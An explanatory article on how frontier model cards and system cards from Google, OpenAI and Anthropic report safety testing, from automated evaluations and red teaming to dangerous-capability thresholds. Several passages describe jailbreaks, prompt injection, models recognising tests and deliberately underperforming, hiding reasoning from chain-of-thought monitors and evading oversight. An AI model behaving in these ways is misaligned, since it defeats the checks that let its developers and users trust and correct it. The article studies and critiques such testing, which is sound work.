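# Safety testing in frontier model cards: automated evaluations, human red teaming and what their results show

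## What is a model card, and what kinds of safety test does it report?

A model card is a public document in which an AI developer describes a model's design, intended use, test results and limitations. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, usually publish one with a major release. It is often the most detailed public account of how the developer tested the model for safety. Google publishes model cards for its Gemini models. OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards, which are similar but longer and often also cover the safeguards around the model.

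### Origins of the format

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). They asked developers to attach a record of one to two pages to every model they release. (The paper is often dated 2019 because they presented it at a conference that January.) Machine learning models had no equivalent of the datasheets that come with electronic components, so buyers had no standard account of how well a model worked, or for whom. Errors therefore came out late. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that face recognition systems companies were already selling failed to detect her face. She and her collaborators later showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women.

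The proposed card has nine sections: basic facts about the model, its intended uses, "factors", metrics, test data, training data, numerical results, ethical questions, and remaining warnings or advice. "Factors" are things that might change how well the model works, such as the person being photographed, the camera or the lighting. Above all, Mitchell and colleagues wanted results broken down by these factors and by combinations of them, with confidence intervals where possible. The first of the paper's two worked examples is a classifier that detects smiles in photographs. Its "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. The second is a classifier for toxic comments. Its first version did badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and its fifth version did better. Mitchell and colleagues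 concluded from the second example that developers should update the card with every release.

Both examples are classifiers. Every item in a classifier's test set has a label, so testers can find the error rate by counting mistakes. A chatbot's reply to a question about explosives has no such label, so someone has to write a policy that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, and then a person or a program has to judge each answer against it. Much of the difficulty in reading current model cards comes from this.

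Mitchell and colleagues also warned that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever writes it, and they doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They called the card "one transparency tool among many" and named third-party audits and adversarial testing as others. Developers now commonly report both in the card, in their own summaries, so these tools are a weaker check on developers than Mitchell and colleagues intended.

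### Model cards and system cards

The term "system card" originated separately at Meta. In *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022), the company described a pilot card for the ranking of posts in the Instagram feed. Meta argued that a model rarely works alone, and that the same image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one product and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier would describe neither product. *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning*, by Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, accordingly defines a system card as an overview of a system's components, how they interact, and how the system uses data.

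OpenAI adopted the name "system card" for generative models. Its *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) credits both earlier formats in a footnote and explains that the document often covers the whole system, including use policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on an image generator, shows why this wider scope matters. Some of the protection comes from ChatGPT, which in some contexts refuses to write the prompt that the image model would need. Tests of the image model alone would miss that protection, while someone testing through ChatGPT could mistake it for a property of the image model.

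*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that people often use both terms for the same documents, and that model cards frequently discuss system-level components. A document's contents are therefore a better guide to its scope than its title.

Safety material has also spread over more documents, so readers may have to consult several to get the full safety record of one model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 takes its overall judgement on the risk of catastrophic misalignment from a separate Risk Report published the month before. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists system cards, addenda to system cards, a dated update and a "model card" for an image classifier. *Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), points out that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" that serve much the same purpose as model cards, while Google pairs its model cards with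 separate safety documents for developers.

### The kinds of test

An **automated evaluation** runs a fixed or generated set of prompts through a model and uses software to score the answers. The simplest kind is a multiple-choice test, such as the public social-bias test BBQ, where the software only compares the chosen option with an answer key. Free-text answers need an automated grader, which is a model or classifier that decides whether an answer breaks a policy. Google calls this an autorater. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024) describes how Google DeepMind used such classifiers on its Gemini Ultra model to imitate human raters, because people could not keep up with the number of tests.

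In a **human evaluation**, people rate the model's answers to set prompts. For the GPT-4 card, OpenAI used both automated and human evaluation to measure how often GPT-4 added information that was not in a given text when told to use only that text. GPT-4 itself classified the answers, and people also evaluated them. The card reports a single result, an improvement of 29 percentage points over the latest GPT-3.5 model "on internal evaluations", without specifying which method produced the figure.

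In **human red teaming**, people deliberately search for ways to make a model fail, adapting as they go. For GPT-4, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts from fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity. They probed early versions of the model, then probed it again as the company added safeguards. **Automated red teaming** uses software, usually another model, to do the searching. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI (2026) reports using over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's refusals across many requests.

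**Third-party testing** is testing by an organisation other than the developer, using people, software or both. Before the release of GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help, and concluded that it probably could not yet do so. Outside evaluators' independence has practical limits. Weidinger and colleagues observe that they need the developer to give them early access to the model, and may also need it to provide computing power and engineering support.

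The labels "automated" and "human" can refer to how a test's prompts are written or to how the model's answers are judged, and developers can choose a method for each step independently. Google's *Evaluate model and system for safety* (2024), a guide for outside developers, suggests taking test prompts from product logs, writing them by hand or generating them with a language model. Either a person or an automated system can judge the answers to any of these prompts.

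| | Software judges the answers | People judge the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **People write the prompts** | Automated evaluation on a hand-written set, such as BBQ | Human evaluation on a hand-written set; human red teaming |
| **Software writes the prompts** | Automated evaluation on a generated set; automated red teaming | Human evaluation of answers to generated prompts |

Tests do not always fit in one cell. Red teaming moves one column to the left when an automated grader scores the answers that red teamers have provoked. The GPT-4 card's tests for hate speech and self-harm advice used "classifiers and human analysis", so they belong in both columns.

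Whoever writes the prompts determines which failures can appear, and whoever judges the answers then determines which of those are counted. Google gives the example of a supposed cave scientist who asks how to make a strong explosive for excavation work. A test set made up only of blunt requests for bomb instructions would never show how the model responds to him. If a card describes a result only as "automated", specialists may have spent months writing the prompts before a model graded the answers, or no person may have taken part at any stage. The first kind of test gives much better evidence about the failures that specialists worry about, though its figure still depends on how accurately the model grades.

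Google also distinguishes evaluations by purpose. The model team uses development evaluations throughout training to compare checkpoints (saved versions of the model) with the criteria for launch. A group outside the model team runs assurance evaluations before a release decision, using prompts that the team cannot see. Weidinger and colleagues say the prompts are kept secret because they can leak into training data, and because a measure that people optimise for tends to stop measuring what it should (Goodhart's law). They call this "arm's-length" testing, but both groups work for Google, so it is not third-party testing.

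### Content safety and dangerous capabilities

A content safety test checks whether a model's answers follow the developer's policies on harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm. The usual measure is the violation rate, the share of test prompts for which the model's answer breaks the policy. Many developers also count unjustified refusals, where the model declines a request that the policy allows, because a model that refused everything would have a violation rate of zero. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether the model could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack.

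Anthropic reports the two kinds of test separately in the Claude Opus 5.5 card. Under "safeguards and harmlessness", it says the model gave harmless answers to single requests slightly less often than its predecessor, mainly on questions about illegal substances. Based on evaluations under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing severe risks, Anthropic treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones.

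Refusing a harmful request is the desired result in a content safety test, but it interferes with a capability evaluation because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Testers therefore often use a version that refuses less. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 5.5, with reduced safety training, to measure how well it could plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. For the same reason, OpenAI often described GPT-4's risks using an early version with minimal safeguards. A capability result may thus describe a model that no customer can use, and comparing it with a violation rate for the released version means comparing two different models.

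A model card can report thorough tests of a model's capabilities but few or no tests of how it responds to users, or the reverse. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate chapters on biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, with distinct evaluations for the thresholds that OpenAI calls High and Critical. Those chapters don't show how the model answers a teenager who asks about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update, comes closer to that question, with sections on safe answers for users under 18, jailbreaks that unfold over several turns, and mental health conversations with simulated adversarial users. It also reports alignment tests, which fit neither category, such as whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives the user about obstacles in its work.

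A model card can mention a danger without reporting a test for it. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examines the cards of models whose trained parameters anyone can download. It found keywords on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers for 256 models, and keywords on harmful bias for 183. But the safety sections often relied on general warnings that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested it or what failures they had seen.

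### Who reads a card

Developers who build products on a model need to know what it is for, where it fails and which version the tests covered. They also need to know which protections come with the model and which belong to the original developer's own product, because they may have to rebuild those themselves. Some evidence suggests that cards influence their choices. *What's documented in AI?* (2024), a study of about 32,000 cards, found that model cards moderately affect how often people download a model.

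A buyer, such as a bank or hospital choosing a system, wants to know what could go wrong in its own use and what safeguards to add. Sidhpurwala and colleagues, of the software company Red Hat, consider known limitations and biases perhaps the most useful part of a system card for buyers, who can add a filter or a human check to address a stated weakness. They add that the lack of a common structure makes products hard to compare. The information a buyer needs may also be missing. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

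Regulators need enough detail on method to tell whether a test supports the claim the developer bases on it, whatever the law requires the developer to disclose. Researchers and outside analysts mostly want to compare releases, so the tests have to stay the same or the developer has to explain what changed. Zvi Mowshowitz makes this kind of comparison from OpenAI's card in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). OpenAI reported that its new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, and that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness, meaning recognition that it is being tested. Mowshowitz takes the similar scores as a sign of decline because he expects such tests to become more misleading as models improve. Others may dispute this reading, but making it at all requires a card that includes the earlier model's results.

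Under the 2019 proposal, model cards were also meant for people affected by a model's decisions, who might use them to seek a remedy. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) records a concern that cards serve practitioners and regulators better than they serve these people. The growing length of cards has probably made this worse. A layperson could follow a two-page card for a smile detector, but separate chapters on High and Critical biological capabilities mean little to anyone who doesn't know OpenAI's thresholds.

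## What does a Gemini model card say about safety testing?

Gemini 3 Pro was Google's most advanced model when it came out in November 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is worth reading closely because later cards in the series, such as the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), refer back to it. It is eight pages long, and nearly all of its safety material is on the last four. Google may revise a card after release, and its index page, *Model cards*, gives only one date for each card, either of publication or of the latest update. The date for Gemini 3 Pro is 18 November 2025.

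### The fields before the safety results

The card opens with the model's design, training data, hardware, distribution and benchmark scores. A few of these entries affect how to read the safety results. Under "model dependencies", Google DeepMind states that Gemini 3 Pro is not a modification or fine-tuned version of an earlier model, so safety results for Gemini 2.5 Pro can't replace tests of the new model. Under "inputs", the card lists text, images, audio and video, but its content safety table has rows for text and images only. The table therefore gives no evidence of how the model responds to, say, a spoken request for help with self-harm.

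The model card's distribution field lists six channels, including the Gemini app, AI Mode in Google's search engine, the programming tool Antigravity, and the Gemini API, which outside developers use to build the model into their own products. The card also lists "product-level mitigations such as safety filtering" among Google's protections, but it doesn't specify which channels have which filters, or whether the filters were on during the tests. A company that builds on the API therefore can't tell from the card how much of the reported safety it will get and how much it has to add.

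Google links to a separate page on methods for its benchmark scores, which cover abilities such as reasoning, tool use and handling long documents. It provides no such link for its content safety results, which cover harms such as hate speech. The links in that part of the card lead to policies, principles and commitments, which explain what Google wants from the model but not how Google tested it.

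### Four types of evaluation

Under the heading "Ethics and Content Safety", Google DeepMind lists four types of evaluation:

- **Training and development evaluations** are automated and human tests that Google ran throughout training and afterwards, to follow the model's progress.
- **Human red teaming** was the work of specialist teams outside the model development team. They covered both the safety policies and what Google calls "desiderata", meaning behaviour that it wants from the model. The card lists the policies but not the desiderata.
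- **Automated red teaming** tests the model "dynamically" and at scale, as a complement to the human red teamers and to fixed sets of prompts.
- **Ethics and safety reviews** took place before the release.

The list shows that Google used people as well as software to test the model, and that the red teamers were not the people who built it. The card omits the number of prompts, the number of red teamers, the hours they spent, the checkpoints they tested and what a review could have stopped. It also doesn't mention third-party testing, although outside groups did test the model.

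Only some of the listed tests have results in the card:

| Type of test | What the card reports |
|---|---|
| Automated development evaluations | A table of five comparisons with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Human development evaluations | No result |
| Human red teaming | A paragraph without figures |
| Automated red teaming | No separate result |
| Ethics and safety reviews | That they took place |
| Frontier safety tests | A table of five risk domains, with a link to a longer report |

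The card's most surprising omission is the results of human evaluation, which would be a natural check on the automated scores. Google states that human evaluations were part of development, but the card does not report what the raters found or how often they agreed with the automated evaluations.

The list also omits assurance evaluations, which use prompts hidden from the model team. Google introduces the list with "included but were not limited to", so it may have run them anyway. But readers can't tell from the card whether any of its published figures come from prompts the model team had never seen.

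### Six content policies

Google DeepMind says its safety policies aim to stop its models from generating harmful content, and it names six kinds:

1. content related to child sexual abuse and exploitation
2. hate speech, such as dehumanising members of protected groups
3. dangerous content, such as promoting suicide or giving instructions for activities that could cause real-world harm
4. harassment, such as encouraging violence against people
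5. sexually explicit content
6. medical advice that contradicts scientific or medical consensus

The list roughly describes what counts as a failure. The sixth item is the least obvious, since it makes some wrong answers about health a safety problem as well as an accuracy problem. But each item is only a heading with an example or two, and a grader would need much fuller rules, which would affect the violation rate. The card doesn't specify, for example, whether a love scene in a novel counts as sexually explicit, or whether advice counts as contrary to consensus when national guidelines disagree.

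Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy, which the card summarises under "acceptable usage", sets separate rules for customers. It forbids using the model for illegal activities, for compromising security, for hateful or sexually explicit purposes, and for misinformation. Misinformation is not among the six kinds of content that the model itself should avoid, though Google again writes "including" before the list, so it may have other policies. The card alone doesn't show whether Google tested how the model responds to requests for false claims about an election, and a rule against misuse by customers is not evidence that the model would refuse them.

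The results table doesn't separate the safety policies. Google describes its text and image tests as "measuring safety policies" and gives one figure for each test. If a new model became better at avoiding harassment and worse at handling suicide, the row would show only the net change. Mitchell and colleagues argued for reporting results separately for different groups of people. The same argument applies to categories of harm, because one bad answer can do much more damage in some categories than in others.

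### Limitations and risks

In the three-sentence "known limitations" field, Google DeepMind writes that Gemini 3 Pro may show some general limitations of foundation models, "such as hallucinations" (false statements that the model presents as fact), that it may occasionally be slow or time out, and that its knowledge ends in January 2025. The cutoff date is precise and useful, because it shows that the model was ten months out of date at release. The warning about hallucinations would apply to any language model, and the card gives no rate or example.

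Two pages later, under "risks and mitigations", Google says the model's main risks are vulnerability to jailbreaks, which it describes as improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro "but still an open research problem", and "possible degradation in multi-turn conversations". These are the card's two most important admissions about safety, but neither appears under "known limitations". A bank's buyer who checked that field, as Sidhpurwala and colleagues would expect, would learn that the model sometimes times out but not that users can jailbreak it.

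Keeping the two fields apart can be justified for jailbreaks, but not for long conversations. A limitation could mean something the model does badly for honest users, and a risk something that needs an attacker, in which case jailbreaks belong where Google put them. But a person who talks to a chatbot for an hour about a personal crisis isn't attacking it, so if the model's behaviour gets worse over that hour, that is a limitation.

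Google doesn't specify what degrades. The model might become less accurate, stop following earlier instructions, or break the safety policies more often. The last seems most likely, because the remark appears in the section on content safety. Google also doesn't say how many turns the degradation takes or how large it is.

The results table has no separate row for either of the two main risks. Its rows cover text prompts, prompts in several languages, prompts with images, the tone of refusals, and unjustified refusals. The card doesn't say whether any of the text prompts contain jailbreaks or run over several turns, so it gives no separate result to support Google's claim that resistance to jailbreaks has improved.

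Google lists similar kinds of mitigations, including filtering the training data, several training methods, the safety policies themselves and filters in the finished products. Each could plausibly help, but the card gives no evidence of how much any of them contributes.

### What "automated" refers to

The Gemini 3 Pro model card covers both automated evaluations and human red teaming. Just above the content safety table, Google DeepMind writes that the table's results are "for automated evaluations and not human evaluation or red teaming". It reports the human red teaming results in prose on the next page, where it writes that safety was similar to or better than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

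Google says that the table shows "some of" the internal safety evaluations from the development phase, but doesn't explain how it chose them. The figures are changes relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they indicate whether the new model did better or worse than the old one on Google's prompts, but not how often either model broke the policies.

People also helped interpret the automated results. Google reviewed flagged content by hand and concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false positives or "not egregious". The words "non-egregious" beside some figures in the table presumably come from this review. The card doesn't say how many answers the reviewers read or how they decided whether one was egregious. They also seem to have read only answers that the software had flagged, so they would not have seen harmful answers that it missed.

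Two smaller details affect how far readers can rely on the card's wording. Google reports that safety tests of Deep Think, an optional mode in which the model works longer on a problem, gave results "consistent with" the original assessment, but it publishes no figures for those tests. A footnote on the order of the table's rows refers to earlier versions of "the 2.5 Flash-Lite model card", which covers a different and much smaller model, so Google evidently carries text over from one card to the next. Standard phrases in a Gemini card may therefore be template wording that nobody reconsidered for the model in question.

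### The frontier safety table and its separate report

The last page of the card covers dangerous capabilities. It follows Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of protocols for identifying the capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks, detecting when a model reaches them, and preparing mitigations. Google calls these levels critical capability levels (CCLs). Below some of them it sets an alert threshold, a lower mark that warns that the CCL may be near. The card's table has five rows, and in every one the verdict is that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CCL:

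| Domain | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Accurate and occasionally usable information, but generally not new or detailed enough to help attackers significantly |
| Cybersecurity | Solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in the first version of a benchmark and none of 13 in the second from start to finish; met the alert threshold |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | More effective than a baseline without generative AI, but no significant gain over earlier models |
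| Machine learning research | Better than the Gemini 2.5 models, but well below the alert threshold |
| Misalignment (exploratory) | Solved 3 of 11 challenges on awareness of its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting undetected |

This table is more informative than the content safety table in that some rows contain absolute scores. But the card doesn't define the levels, so a reader can't judge how close 11 out of 12 comes to a severe risk. For that, the card links to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), which contains the same table and the reasoning behind it.

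For the cyber domain, Google DeepMind studied more than ten of the highest-impact cyber attacks of the previous 15 years. Working with one or two experts on each case, it estimated how much every stage of the attack had cost, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and how much of that stage AI could automate. The benchmark challenges are meant to measure how much money the model would save an attacker on average. A model reaches the CCL only if its help would lead to severe additional expected harm. Gemini 3 Pro could therefore solve nearly all of the older challenges without reaching the CCL. However, the last step, from solved challenges to expected harm, depends heavily on expert judgement.

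For CBRN risks, Google used several methods that make up for one another's weaknesses:

- **Multiple-choice questions** test scientific knowledge. Google shuffled the answer options and asked each question repeatedly to reduce the effect of chance. Low scores suggest that a model can't help much. High scores prove little, because an attacker needs such knowledge but also needs a good deal more.
- **Open-ended questions** show whether the model can apply its knowledge to a threat. The answers were mostly accurate, but offered little that was not already on the web and lacked the detail that an attacker with modest resources would need.
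- **Expert red teaming** uses scenarios divided into stages. For each stage the experts have a summary of what someone could find with the internet alone, and they try to get something better out of the model. The gain was mostly in time saved.
- **A laboratory trial** by an outside organisation, Panoplia Laboratories, randomly assigned novices to work with language models or with the internet only. Google used its preliminary results, which came from earlier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

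Google then made what it calls a "holistic, expert-led decision". It publishes the evidence and the decision but no rule connecting them, so outsiders can check whether the decision is plausible but can't derive it from the evidence.

According to the report, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which Google released in August 2025, reached the alert threshold for CBRN. Google at first could not rule out that the model had reached the CCL, but later decided that it had not. Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold, although it scored significantly higher than earlier Gemini models on a set of biology benchmarks. Between the two releases, Google had revised its framework to assess the additional harm likely in the real world instead of concentrating on capability alone. The new approach may well be better, but it is partly why the newer model looks safer than the older one, and the card mentions only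 that Google used its "latest" framework, of September 2025.

Google DeepMind ran its full set of CBRN tests on "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro, and the outside groups also tested an earlier version. General capability tests found no material change in the final model, and Google ran limited additional CBRN tests on it as a precaution. This is a reasonable way to meet a release date, but the model card presents the results simply as those of "Gemini 3 Pro".

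Google describes the outside testing only in the report. It chose specialist groups, which used their own methods, and does not name those that tested for CBRN risks. On chemical and biological risks, the testers found that the model could save technically trained users time but gave less trained users minimal and sometimes negative value. On radiological and nuclear risks, they rated its potential for misuse as "moderate", the second of four levels, but judged its answers too incomplete to help significantly. Google says both findings are consistent with its own.

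How much outside testers can discover depends on their access. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a review of AI companies by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, describes the access they had to the previous model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers could query a preview version with the safety filters off, but could not examine its inner workings. The longest period of continuous access was between three and five weeks. If the terms were similar for Gemini 3 Pro, testers had a fair chance of finding what the model would say without filters, but were unlikely to find anything that requires months of work or access to its internals.

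### Gemini 4 Argon

Google first released its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon, to trusted cybersecurity defenders on 30 September 2026. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* attributes this restriction to the model's advanced cyber capabilities. Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 13 October, which is the date of Kavukcuoglu's (2026) announcement, *Gemini 4 Argon*, and the date Google's index gives for the model card.

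Zvi Mowshowitz counts 14 pages in the Argon card and 217 in the accompanying report. By his summary, the card has changed little since Gemini 3 Pro. The stated limitations are still hallucinations and occasional slowness. The knowledge cutoff is now March 2026, though Google warns that knowledge in some domains may be older. Google lists the same mix of evaluations and keeps its safety policies. The frontier safety verdict has changed, because Google can no longer rule out that the model has reached some of its thresholds.

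The larger change is that the second document now covers ordinary safety as well as severe risks. Google has divided its safety material between a short card and a longer text for some time. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), for example, refers readers to a technical report on the whole 2.5 series for more detail. For Gemini 3 Pro, the longer text dealt with severe risks, so only the card covered content safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers both, and discusses severe risks at greater length than before. According to Mowshowitz, it reports that hallucination rates fell by more than two thirds, responses on physical and mental health improved, and the model is less likely to continue with tasks it can't complete. The Gemini 3 Pro card had mentioned hallucinations only as something that "may" occur.

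The new report also gives more detail on method. The chapters on CBRN, cyber and manipulation risks each have sections on threat models and assessment against Google's thresholds. The report also covers elicitation, which means getting the model to show its full ability during a test. A poorly prompted model can seem less dangerous than it is. The CBRN chapter has a section on whether the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, which would affect every other result in the chapter.

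The model card discusses mitigations in two places. An early chapter describes them, from training to monitoring after release and the Fairwind Program, which gave the cyber defenders access. According to Mowshowitz, Google runs several kinds of classifier while the model is in use, along with probes of its internal state and monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before answering. Google says it avoids training the model against these monitors, since a model trained that way might learn to hide its reasoning. Mowshowitz wanted more detail and notes that Google keeps much of this vague to protect trade secrets.

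A later chapter reports tests of the safeguards, starting with "coverage evaluations" for cyber and CBRN requests, followed by tests of how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks and how severe the successful ones are. The Gemini 3 Pro card named jailbreaks as a main risk but gave no measurement, so these tests fill a gap, at least for the most dangerous subjects. Google also tested prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the model in a web page, an email or a piece of code. Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon*, an Italian press account of the safeguards, says Google found that the model followed the hidden instructions in 0.7% of cases. Dragan and Popa (2026) describe Google's approach for a wider public in a blog post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*.

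Google's report covers outside testing in a general section and in a section of about a page in each of the three misuse chapters. This coverage is still short compared with Google's own assessments, and the CBRN chapter alone is about 12 pages long. But outside findings now have a fixed place next to the internal results on the same risk, which makes the two easier to compare.

New assessments cover loss of control, the danger that people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. One examines how far AI has automated research inside Google DeepMind. Its main findings, according to Google, are that AI has not significantly sped up the research process from end to end, and that some parts are becoming automated while people remain involved.

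In the executive summary, Google says it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" three thresholds, which concern cyber attacks, biological weapons, and the ability to evade human oversight. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards, and the public can't use that version. "Approaching" is weaker than the designation in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where Google says it labels a model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" if the evidence leaves that possibility open. It is unclear from the summary's wording alone whether Google thinks Argon might already be over a threshold or only near one.

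Mowshowitz welcomes the report's length but finds the report frustrating because it often gives scores with no way to tell what they mean. Google sometimes compares Argon with Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and sometimes with Gemini 3.8 Flash, from September. His most specific complaint is that the company chooses whichever comparison lets Argon win, which he finds clearest in the results on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

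Some of the switching between comparison models could have an innocent explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the natural predecessor in size and purpose, Gemini 3.8 Flash is more recent, and Google may not have run every test on both. But whatever the motive, a reader who sees Argon beat 3.1 Pro on one test and 3.8 Flash on another can't tell whether it did worse than the omitted model on either test. Google's 217-page report had room for a column for each model. The Gemini 3 Pro card, though short, used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the comparison in every row of its content safety table.

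## How do other developers' cards describe their testing?

OpenAI and Anthropic generally disclose more than Google about the conditions of each test. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model, on 3 September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains where many of the prompts came from, whether safeguards were on and, for some tests, how uncertain the result is. Anthropic gives some of the same information in its cards for the Claude models. Both companies also publish absolute rates, such as the share of attacks a model refused, whereas Google's content safety table for Gemini 3 Pro has none.

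### Where the prompts come from

OpenAI's main content safety test, the Production Benchmarks, is a set of conversations that represent difficult cases from real use of its products. OpenAI introduced it because recent models were close to the maximum score on its older "Standard" tests. It built the new set around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and it warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. A model that fails one in ten of these conversations could still fail only a tiny share of ordinary ChatGPT conversations.

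OpenAI measures factual errors in much the same way. It takes anonymised ChatGPT conversations in which users flagged a mistake, then counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. These rates, too, are far higher than a typical user would see.

OpenAI used attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to write jailbreak prompts that would get past GPT models' refusals on biology, violence and cyber attacks. It kept a fixed set of these prompts for testing. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, refused only 5.8% of the "high risk" biology prompts, while Astra refused 97.3%. Part of this gap comes from how OpenAI made the set. The attackers targeted earlier GPT models, so those models were likely to fail on the prompts, and OpenAI says that their low scores are expected for this reason. A set of jailbreaks developed against Astra would put Astra at a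 disadvantage instead.

Half of the jailbreak prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had not used in training, which tested whether Astra's resistance extends to unfamiliar attacks. The published table combines the results for the two halves, but even if every failure were in the unfamiliar half, Astra would still have refused about 95% of the high-risk biology prompts and about 83% of the cyber prompts in that half.

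Anthropic groups its standard tests by subject: requests that touch on its Usage Policy, user wellbeing, and bias and integrity. It sometimes changes the test sets. In the Claude Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic says it updated its tracking and surveillance prompts to keep up with new threats. *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of the appendix to the Claude Mythos Preview card, lists three more changes. Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and disordered eating into separate tests, and merged two tests on child sexual exploitation.

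Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 97.84% of the single requests that broke the policy, 1.4 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.6. The overall rate depends on which categories are included, so the comparison is sound only if Anthropic ran both models on the revised list of categories. Readers who take Opus 4.6's rate from its own card may be comparing averages over different categories.

### How a failure is counted

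For the Production Benchmarks, OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which the model's answer and actions stayed within its policies. It mentions graders in this part of the card but doesn't say what they are or how often they are wrong.

OpenAI is much more exact about some other scores. On HealthBench, a public test of answers to health questions, longer answers tend to score higher, so OpenAI adjusts for length and publishes the formula. In the version for clinicians, an answer loses 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000. Astra scored 68.2 with answers that averaged 3,185 characters, so the penalty was about 3.5 points and the adjusted score was 64.7. People outside OpenAI can check this calculation, but they can't similarly check how the company scored an answer about violence.

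The unit being scored also varies. OpenAI's standard tests score only the final answer. In its tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user replies to the model throughout a conversation, and OpenAI scores every message the model sends. The result is the share of safe messages, which can be much higher than the share of safe conversations. If 98% of messages were safe, the model sent 20 messages in each conversation, and failures were random, about a third of conversations (1 − 0.98²⁰) would contain at least one unsafe message. Failures probably cluster in a few difficult conversations, so the true share would be lower, but it can't be calculated from the message rate alone.

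Another of OpenAI's tests gives an attacker model several attempts at a jailbreak and lets it change its approach after each reply. The tested model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any attempt. If the model has a probability *p* of failing each attempt and the attempts are independent, it passes all *n* with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 2%, the probability of passing is 98% for one attempt and 36% for fifty. OpenAI plots the pass rate against the number of attempts, which is more useful than a single figure because a determined attacker will try more than once.

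Anthropic's results show why it's worth testing single requests and longer conversations separately. Claude Opus 5.5 performed slightly worse on single requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but performed worse on tracking and surveillance, and on influence operations. A buyer who saw only the single-request results would miss the decline on surveillance.

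### Safeguards on or off

OpenAI ran the Production Benchmarks and the jailbreak tests on the model alone, without the classifiers and other protections around it in ChatGPT, to see whether the model's own behaviour was good enough. But for users under 18, it tested the model with the protections for that age group in place. It also tested the model on difficult conversations about self-harm and violence with a safeguard called "safety context", which combines warning signs from several conversations. So results a page or two apart in the same card can come from different configurations.

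A model's configuration can make a large difference to its results, as OpenAI's tests of office work show. The models used email, web browsers and sales software under ambiguous instructions that made harmful mistakes, such as unauthorised purchases, likely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without its confirmation policy, an instruction that tells the model when it must stop and ask the user. The policy, which is on by default for users, reduced the rate of harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. This narrowed the gap between the two models from about 15 percentage points to 5.

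Of two older models, GPT-5.6 Luna did slightly worse than GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy, at 19.7%, and slightly better with it, at 7.2%. OpenAI gives no margins of error for these figures, so the reversal may be due to chance.

Anthropic releases some models in two configurations. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Mythos 5.1, so Fable's answers to a question about a pathogen could be quite different from the ones Anthropic tested. The difference probably matters little for subjects the extra safeguards don't cover, such as self-harm.

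Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.8 compares the model's cyber capabilities with those of Claude Opus 4.7, both with and without safeguards. On most of the tests, Opus 4.8 was somewhat more capable when neither model had safeguards and about as capable when both did. Readers need the first result to judge what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and the second to judge what an ordinary customer can get from it.

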